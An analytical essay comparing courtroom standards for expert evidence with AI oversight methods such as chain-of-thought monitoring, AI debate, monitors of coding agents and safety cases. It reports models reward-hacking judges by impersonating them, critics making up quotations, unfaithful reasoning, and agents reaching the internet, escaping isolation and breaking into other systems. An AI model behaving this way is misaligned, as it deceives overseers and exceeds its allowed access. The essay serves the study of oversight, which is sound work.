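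OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the reasoning of Astra, a leading commercial model, is also harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and sometimes almost none. The gap narrows when Astra writes more. But on one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave an "independent-looking rationale", even when the chain was longer. Astra's final answers to those questions cited the change more often than Sol's did, the reverse of the pattern in Young's data, so a court would want to see both the chain of thought and the final answer.

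Astra may need to write down less of its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve competition mathematics problems with a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training. If the trend is real, more of the reasoning will go unwritten, and explanations written afterwards will be harder to check.

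OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depended partly on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra produced less reasoning to read.

### Human experts also find their reasons afterwards

People would not do especially well on a planted-hint test either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right most often. They said they had chosen on quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

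Forensic examiners have training and written procedures, but they can still reason in circles. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Three FBI examiners and an independent examiner appointed by the court agreed on the match. The Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that examiners had used circular reasoning, "finding" details in the smudged print after seeing them in Mayfield's clear one.

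Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006) used that mistake in an experiment. They gave five experienced examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had declared matches about five years earlier. The researchers told them the prints were the ones from the Mayfield error and asked them to ignore this. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one repeated the original conclusion.

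Five people is a tiny sample, and a larger study found no such effect. Lisa Hall and Emma Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint experts the same print, telling some that it came from a forgery case and others that it came from a murder case. The type of crime made no significant difference to their decisions. The two results are compatible, because mentioning the Mayfield error tells examiners what the answer is, while mentioning a murder only raises the stakes. The prompt about the hospital's consultant is more like the Mayfield experiment.

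Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2015) asked 170 fingerprint examiners to mark the details they saw in a crime-scene print, then showed them a possible match. In 90.3 per cent of the cases where examiners declared a match, they added or removed details after seeing the second print. Some of these changes are legitimate, because a clear print can help someone interpret a smudged one. But in the study's only false match, the examiner had added almost all the supposedly matching details after seeing the second print. A list of matching details in a report is therefore poor evidence that those details led to the conclusion.

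PCAST's remedy was for examiners to record their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's. An expert using a model can similarly leave the client's position out of the prompt. Models are also easier to retest than people. Dror had to wait years for his examiners to forget a pair of prints, but anyone with access to the same model can start a fresh session in seconds. The engineer in the Houston explosion case asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was not at fault, and the victims' lawyers could have asked it to show that 3M was entirely at fault. If it had produced equally confident reports for both sides, they would have been hard to explain to a jury.

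### Does a court need an explanation or an error rate?

The debate over Rule 707 divided lawyers who want judges to be able to trace a system's reasoning from lawyers who would accept good testing instead. The case for requiring an explanation runs roughly like this:

1. A court may rely on an answer only if it has good reason to think the system handled this case properly.
2. An error rate describes a group of cases, and this one may differ from them.
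3. To know whether the difference matters, the court has to know which facts the system relied on.
4. Only an explanation of the system's reasoning can tell it that.

The first three premises are plausible, but premise 4 is open to a serious objection. A false explanation would mislead the court about exactly what it needs to know. Finding out whether a model's explanations are true means testing many of them, which produces another error rate. Requiring an explanation therefore does not remove the need for measurement. Premise 4 also leaves out the option of changing one fact in the prompt and running the model again.

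The case for accepting a low error rate instead goes like this:

1. The court needs to know whether the answer is right, and an explanation is useful only as evidence of that.
2. A black-box study of similar cases measures how often the system is right.
3. Courts already accept fingerprint examiners on this basis, although nobody can inspect their thinking.
4. So a court may rely on a system with a low enough error rate, even if nobody can explain it.

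The problem with premise 2 is the word "similar". Suppose a program reads scans accurately in a study of 10,000 patients, all scanned on one manufacturer's machines. Whether the result applies to a scan from another machine depends on what the program responds to, which testers cannot learn from the error rate. They can try a second machine, but they cannot test every difference, so they need some understanding of the program to choose which ones to test. Some questions also have no known answers to test against, such as the economist's question of how much profit a company lost after a fire.

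The error-rate argument seems stronger for narrow, recurring tasks, such as comparing voices or faces. Researchers can create thousands of test cases for these tasks, and a written explanation would add little. Similarly, under the draft note to Rule 707, good validation studies can overcome the presumption against systems nobody can explain.

When a model gives a one-off opinion about what caused an injury or a loss, the court has little to evaluate except the model's explanation. The court can treat the chain of thought as a list of claims and ask a human expert to check each one against the records, without assuming that it accurately describes what happened inside the model. If the expert cannot check an essential step, the court should not accept that step just because the model explains it fluently.

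### When a machine can check every step

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check the entire argument. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks that each step follows from the previous ones. A proof's validity does not depend on how its author found it, so faithfulness does not matter here.

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) applies formal verification to patents. A patent claim lists the elements of an invention, and a product normally infringes the claim only if it has all of them. AI splits the claim into elements, finds relevant passages in the product's documents and gives each element a match score between 0 and 1. Lean, a proof assistant, then certifies the calculations that combine the scores.

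In a simplified version with three equally important elements, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 give

$$\frac{0.9+0.9+0.6}{3} = 80\%$$

coverage. If the AI misread a data sheet and the product lacks the last element, the correct figure is 60 per cent. Lean would certify either calculation, because it checks the arithmetic and not the data sheet. The AI might also leave out an element when it splits up the claim, in which case Lean would certify a correct calculation about the wrong claim. And 80 per cent coverage does not mean that the product probably infringes, since one missing element can be enough to defeat the claim.

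Koomullil is open about most of this and compares the system to a calculator that guarantees the sums but not the figures someone types in. A proof "checked by Lean" can still have gaps, because Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that lets an author skip a step, and a proof containing it can still pass the kernel's check. The system therefore also audits which assumptions each certificate depends on. A table in the paper lists what Lean has verified, including the main coverage calculation. Many of the paper's other theorems, including those for deciding whether a company is free to sell a product, are still informal sketches.

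A certificate like this would help a court much as the economist's spreadsheet does, but with a stronger guarantee that the calculation is right. The opposing expert could skip checking the arithmetic and focus on how the AI read the claim and the documents. The paper's only case study uses an invented patent claim for a memory module, so it gives no error rate for that reading. Someone could measure one by running the system on patents that courts have already ruled on and comparing its element-by-element scores with the judges' findings.

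## Can opposing arguments help a judge who knows less?

A judge who cannot check an expert's argument can still hear from someone trying to refute it. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court named cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the proper ways to attack evidence that is "shaky but admissible". AI researchers have proposed a similar method in which two models argue opposite sides and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Psychologists have tested the courtroom methods on mock jurors, and AI researchers have been testing theirs since 2018.

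### Do cross-examination and rival experts help jurors?

Jurors need help spotting flaws in expert evidence. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 adults eligible for jury service read about a child abuse trial in which the defence's expert described his own study of witness memory. The study was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Participants rated the expert evidence lower if the study had no control group, but not if it had a confound (another difference between the groups that could explain the result) or room for experimenter bias. People also overlook sample size unless somebody explains it, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, so a juror may not see why a test on 30 cases is worth less than one on 3,000.

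Cross-examination can help if the lawyer knows what to ask. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors heard one expert with a high-quality study and one with a low-quality study. They were better at telling the two apart when cross-examination exposed the flaws in the weaker study, partly because the cross-examination made their deliberations more productive. Earlier experiments had mixed results, perhaps because jurors in some of them never deliberated.

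In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) gave jurors at a county courthouse a hypothetical case in which the main prosecution witness was a forensic dentist. Jurors found him less credible and were less likely to convict if he admitted that his interpretation was subjective or that he had seen irrelevant information that could bias it.

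That is a sensible response to a forensic dentist, but a safeguard should not also discredit sound evidence. Psychologists distinguish sensitivity, where jurors discount weak evidence more than strong, from scepticism, where they discount both. Opposing experts may produce mostly scepticism. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) varied the quality of an expert's study and whether a second expert criticised it. The second expert made mock jurors more doubtful of expert testimony in general, without helping them tell good studies from bad ones.

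Cross-examination can even turn jurors against an expert's point. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a review of research on rape trials, describes a mock trial in which cross-examination reversed the effect of expert testimony. Critics objected that the questioning went further than a real court would allow.

Warnings from the judge have a similar problem. New Jersey judges can tell jurors in detail why eyewitnesses make mistakes. Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson (2015) showed 335 people a murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The odds of a guilty vote were about two and a half times as high with a standard instruction as with New Jersey's. But New Jersey's instruction made people discount strong and weak identifications equally. The warning about machine error in the draft note to Rule 707 may have the same effect, although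 jurors might respond differently to a warning about software.

There is much less research on how jurors weigh AI evidence. In a related study, Brandon Garrett, William Crozier and Rebecca Grady (2020) gave 897 people written testimony about either a fingerprint or a new voice comparison technique. Participants were more sceptical of the voice technique to begin with. Including an error rate made those who read about the fingerprint less likely to convict, but had little effect on those who read about the voice comparison. Jurors may therefore be less impressed by unfamiliar technology than lawyers fear, though the participants read an examiner's testimony, not a program's output.

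*Making Science Clear in Court*, a researcher's overview from the Association for Psychological Science, concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws.

### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The basic version has five steps:

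1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both models get better at winning.

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one model has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every beach and air fare, because each model has a reason to raise only the strongest point against the other's answer.

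The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, well-trained debaters should settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

A debate can also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. Alice must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds (because $2^{20}$ is roughly a million) they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

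Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could use a debate to settle a huge class of problems, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The proof assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power.

They also ran a small experiment in which the debaters argued about a handwritten digit by revealing one pixel at a time to a simple image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The debaters could not fake a pixel, and the paper notes that debate works only if whatever they reveal "cannot be a lie".

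### What happened when language models debated

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate using questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but software marked for the judge which of their quotations were genuine. In a comparison arrangement called consultancy, some judges questioned a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate helped judges more than consultancy did, and it helped most when the debaters were most persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

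Much of that gain seems to come from hiding the story from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions with images. Debate generally beat consultancy. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and even then the judge did better when given the text. In court, a rival expert may produce documents the jury has not seen or explain what is wrong with those it has. These experiments supported debate mainly as a way to give the judge information it lacks.

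In a newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debaters had no secret text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. The table gives accuracy without help and then with it. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

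| Judge | One-sided advice | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Language models, Khan and colleagues | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |
| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | Not tested | 85% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 84% → 77% | 85% → 79% |

In the 2026 result, people's accuracy rose by about 16 points after debate, but the percentages correspond to only 53 right answers out of 92, and coin tosses would average 46. Debate corrected many false beliefs but did not make these judges reliable. The AI judges probably had less to gain because they knew many of the facts from training. Claude Sonnet 4's drop after debate could be chance.

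Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest a more specific reason for the mixed results. In their study, one model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether the solution is right, and a weaker model judges. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which mostly summarised the objections as if they were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is easy to test for this pattern before relying on a critic.

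People who use AI usually know that it is right more often than not, which gives them a reason to defer to it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people to discuss hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that got 75 per cent of them right. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped when the model was wrong but not overall. An overall improvement is hard to get because the model is usually right. A gain of 9 percentage points on the quarter of questions it gets wrong is cancelled out if accuracy falls by 3 points on the rest.

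### Training models to win

The experiments with language models described so far mostly tested models that had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

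The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, with a reward for making the solution lose. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the reward came from the true answers. Debate therefore closed

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because on a task with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

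Without a word limit, the critic also learned to win almost every debate by writing at great length. With an even weaker judge, it learned to make up quotations from the solution. The researchers usually responded with a limit of 50 to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can count the primes in each half. If he couldn't, Alice might get away with the false total. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know a long argument is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

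Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that RSA-2048 has no factors below some number $X$ and none above $X$, and so must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, and splitting the range again does not help.

A judge could probably learn to distrust that trick. The researchers were more worried by their trials with human debaters, because they could build similar arguments for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge can't identify the dishonest ones by their length.

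Checking steps at random is not much use either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. If 100 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent. Random checks therefore work well only for arguments that would still hold despite a few mistakes.

Barnes and Christiano did find an answer to a simpler trick, in which a debater changes the meaning of an earlier statement. They save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. Lawyers question witnesses before trial for a similar reason, but a witness remembers what has already happened in the case.

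### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller claims until a person can check one directly. The prover's reward is larger when it exposes a larger error in the estimates, but only if it gets the direction right.

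Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the same thing happens again inside that part, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover gains very little, and the estimator can keep saying the whole claim is false without locating the mistake.

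The guarantee for an honest prover has conditions. The prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable. If each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, stability requires

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some reasonably small number $\rho$. Take the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Its $\rho$ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. An argument with 100 essential steps has a $\rho$ of 100. Even if each step has only a 1 per cent chance of error, the conclusion could be certain to fail, because the errors might never occur together.

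The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. This is cautious, but it would exclude many long mathematical proofs, which are better suited to a proof checker such as Lean. The estimator's work also grows roughly in proportion to $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split, and this factor is 64 for two parts and over a billion for ten. The theorem is still fairly new, and the July 2026 revision corrected an error in the first version's main result.

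### Courtrooms and AI debates compared

AI debaters usually have equal resources because they are copies of one model, and running a second copy costs little. Litigants often have unequal resources. Keith Harward, for example, could not find a bite mark expert to contradict the prosecution's.

The drawback of using copies of one model as debaters is that they share blind spots. If the model has learned something false, both debaters may take it for granted, much as two bite mark analysts may accept the same unsound method. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. If this holds for factual questions too, a model with a false belief would argue less persuasively when assigned the true answer. Adding judges does not solve the problem. When Carro and colleagues gave most of a panel of identical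 AI judges the same false belief, voting preserved the error, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three.

Courts are better than AI debates at getting new evidence. The defence in the *Anderson* DNA case could have run TrueAllele on about 27,000 other profiles, but a debater often has only words to offer. The made-up quotations show the risk of relying on words alone. If a critic could run code or open an experiment log, and the results went straight to the judge, the judge would not have to rely only on the critic's honesty.

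Incentives are a problem in both settings. English rules require experts to put their duty to the court before the client who pays them. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar when they told their critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. But training still rewarded the critic for making the solution lose, and it nitpicked as much as a critic told to attack. People have consciences and reputations, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that instructions cannot make up for a reward that favours one side.

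*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues mathematically that if training scores a responding debater only by its worst case, every strategy is equally good, because no response changes the outcome in that case. Scoring the debater by regret, or how far it falls short of the best available strategy, gives it a reason to look for real mistakes.

### Reviewers who do not have to win

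The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments was free to agree with the solution, which makes it more like a court-appointed reviewer than a hired expert. Nearly all the benefit to the judge came from its opening verdict, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Such a reviewer needs fewer resources than a full debate and has less reason to invent faults, but it may not be as independent as it seems, as was the case with one of the experts the trial judge appointed in *Gissantaner*.

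Another option is a joint meeting of experts, like those English civil courts can order. AI supervisors could have models from two different developers assess the same work separately, then compare their reasons. The supervisors could spend most of their time on the disputes. They would also need to check some points of agreement, since experts can agree and still be wrong, as four fingerprint examiners were when they matched a print to Brandon Mayfield.

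Requiring the models to agree would probably be a mistake. When Carro and colleagues required three identical AI judges to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Discussion did not help the human judges either. Their accuracy was 63 per cent after the debate and 62 per cent after they discussed it. Weighting their separate votes by confidence gave 65 per cent. Reviewers should therefore record their opinions before they meet, so that a supervisor can see who changed their mind and ask why.

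## What would a validation regime for AI oversight require?

An impartial reviewer can still be wrong, and a supervisor who relies on one needs to know how often. Courts have long asked how often forensic methods are wrong, and their demands translate fairly easily into requirements for AI oversight.

Suppose a software company runs coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. A second model, the monitor, reads the log of each task and flags the log if the agent seems to have bypassed a restriction. The company wants its engineers to read only the flagged logs.

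### Six requirements

A court that treated the monitor like a DNA program would probably want the following:

1. The developer states what the monitor is for. "Detects misbehaviour" is too vague to test, but "flags attempts by coding agents to reach the internet" is not.
2. Testers try it on realistic cases whose answers they know, such as full-length logs in which somebody has planted a fault.
3. The developer publishes the share of faults the monitor misses and the share of sound tasks it wrongly flags, with the number of cases behind each figure.
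4. People with no stake in the result also test it, with enough access to do so properly.
5. The developer keeps the test logs, prompts, scores and software versions, so that someone else can reproduce the result.
6. Someone repeats the tests when a model changes.

The draft note to Rule 707 covers most of this, but repeat testing is not among its five checks.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, compares the first requirement to medicine, where researchers test a drug for a specific illness, at a specific dose, in a specific type of patient. AI developers more often publish general benchmark results.

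Realistic cases are harder to get. In July 2026 OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of jobs in which a model had misbehaved inside the company. The system caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be low in severity. Real incidents make good test material, but OpenAI could replay only misbehaviour that somebody had already noticed. An outside tester might also have disagreed about severity, since in one missed case a model had tried, without a good reason, to log in to other employees' computing environments.

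Published error rates need supporting records that outsiders can check. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its blog post first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that the figure had dropped to 2 per cent within hours, and that the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had fallen from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. That may well be true, but an outsider would need the test cases and scoring rules to verify it.

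The models that do the checking should also be independent of the models they check. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, AI tools that answer questions about another model's internal workings. The researchers built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from one fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other's fixation more reliably than its own. A company that builds its monitor from the same model as its agents could therefore miss flaws that the monitor and agents share.

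The last requirement depends on what counts as a change. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games: 70.3 per cent with the standard test set-up and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. R&D World reports that a similar software adapter for GPT-6 Astra preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls. So new software around a model can matter as much as a new model. The monitor may also need retesting when only the agents it watches change. If it learned to spot trouble in the long reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, it may do worse on Astra, which writes much less.

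### A thousand false alarms

Suppose the company's agents complete 100,000 tasks, 10 of them faulty. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound tasks | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

The share of flagged tasks that are really faulty is

$$\frac{9}{9+1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%,$$

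or about one in 112. The monitor is still useful, because it has cut the engineers' reading by 99 per cent. At ten minutes a log, the flagged tasks would take one person about four weeks, whereas all 100,000 would take around eight years.

Over four weeks of false alarms, a reviewer who has cleared a hundred flagged logs in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. If the engineers recognise only two-thirds of the nine faults the monitor flags, the company catches 6 of the 10. The company should therefore test the monitor and its reviewers together, by slipping logs with known faults into the engineers' queue. Cutting false alarms would help more than getting the monitor to catch the tenth fault. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about one flag in 12 would be real, and the engineers would finish their review in less than three days.

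The company would also like to find the fault the monitor missed, but a random sample of 1,000 unflagged logs would have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even if all 1,000 logs were clean, the upper bound from the $3/n$ rule would be a fault rate of 0.3 per cent, or nearly 300 missed faults.

The catch rate therefore has to be measured on known faults, and ten are too few. Catching 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 61 per cent. With 270 out of 300, the lower limit rises to about 87 per cent.

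### How good are AI judges?

The monitor checks for something definite. Results are much less encouraging for other reviewers, who must judge whether an argument is convincing or a research plan is worth funding.

Bavaresco (2025) describes a collection of more than 70,000 examples with human judgments for testing AI judges. The models agreed well with people on some tasks, such as deciding whether a text followed instructions, but were inconsistent on others. Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably improve agreement.

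*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher.

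Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty, so even Fable 5's result is close to what luck could produce. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Astra's result could also be luck, unless its score was under about 40 per cent. The rerun is decent evidence that this kind of judgment has not improved along with the models' other abilities, but weak evidence that Astra's judgment is worse than chance.

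TASTE also shows how hard it can be to find cases with known answers. Before discussion, the researchers' agreement was only 53 per cent. Discussing the cases and dropping the less confident judgments raised it to 68 per cent, and keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77 per cent. The remaining pairs are therefore the clearest comparisons, and closer calls may have no agreed answer to test a model against. A model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

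A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong thought that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and seemingly had no web search. The complaint is reasonable, and more time might raise both scores. But a supervisor who uses AI to sort through thousands of proposals will probably give each one a quick look too.

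Models do much better when the outcome has a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37).

The two tests measure different skills and mostly involve different models, so their results do not conflict. Together, they suggest that AI may produce research much faster than it learns to tell which research is worth doing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, is asking for benchmarks on tasks such as research advice, where no single answer is verifiably right. Until good benchmarks exist, a developer who uses an AI judge for such work will be relying on opinions with no known error rate, as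 courts do when they admit bite mark analysis.

### Making the developer prove it

In court, the party offering a method must show that it is reliable. The closest equivalent in AI is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases first, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced AI systems should likewise be able to explain why those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A developer whose explanation has a gap has not made the case, even if critics have not proved that the system is dangerous.

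A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller ones that evidence can support. The software company might claim that no agent can send its data to the internet before someone stops it. That requires at least four things to be true:

- every action an agent takes appears in the log;
- the monitor catches nearly all attempts;
- a person looks at each flag quickly;
- that person can stop the job in time.

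The monitor's error rate supports only the second claim, and an incident at OpenAI shows why the others matter. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. But OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. It has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop may matter more, because the central control does not help while people are still deciding whether to use it.

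OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models show unexpected behaviour at each new level of ability.

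In November, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves from research to use by staff to public release, and needs a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet count on a model to behave well. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may halt training or delay a release if the evidence is insufficient.

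This puts the burden of proof in the right place, but OpenAI also decides whether it has met that burden. An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation oversees them. Nobody would let a prosecutor rule on the admissibility of his own evidence, even if he might be conscientious about it. Independent judges still admitted bite-mark evidence, so a company reviewing its own product under commercial pressure could easily do worse. OpenAI supports two California bills that might help. SB 813 addresses the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405 addresses standards for AI auditors.

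A safety case also needs a definition of "safe enough". According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI treats a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition specifies which harms count but not how improbable they must be, and a reviewer would need that probability to compare with the monitor's error rate.

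### What outside evaluators can see

Some evaluators now get more access to AI models than the public does. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone misuse biology. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October, three weeks before release. SecureBio could test the model with all its safeguards, with only the outer filters switched off, and in a version with no biological safeguards.

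The access exposed a problem that a tester with an ordinary account would have missed. Unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the outer filters were off. The filters had hidden this, because every version with full safeguards refused. SecureBio sent its first findings after four days, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

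Ordinary accounts can also give misleading results in the other direction. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5 in which its safeguards blocked many harmless science questions. The model scored 93.18 per cent on one set of graduate-level questions, but only 55.56 per cent if refusals counted as wrong answers. Neither figure measures how well the model would answer with the safeguards removed.

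Someone testing the software company's monitor would instead need to read internal logs, plant faults in them and see the monitor's raw scores, including those just below the threshold for a flag. These logs contain trade secrets, but the New Jersey court in *Pickett* managed that problem with a protective order. Outsiders had some access of this kind after an accident in July 2026, when a research model at OpenAI escaped its isolation during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then published their own reports on the incident.

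First Proof (2026) is a good example of an independent test in mathematics. It had 30 expert referees grade anonymised solutions by five AI systems to ten research problems. Wrong answers lost marks, which favoured systems that reported when they were stuck. The organisers published the problems, solutions, source code, referees' reports, costs and logs. Ten problems are too few for a precise error rate, but anyone could now give the same solutions to an AI judge and compare its marks with the referees'.

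### Where the comparison with courts is weakest

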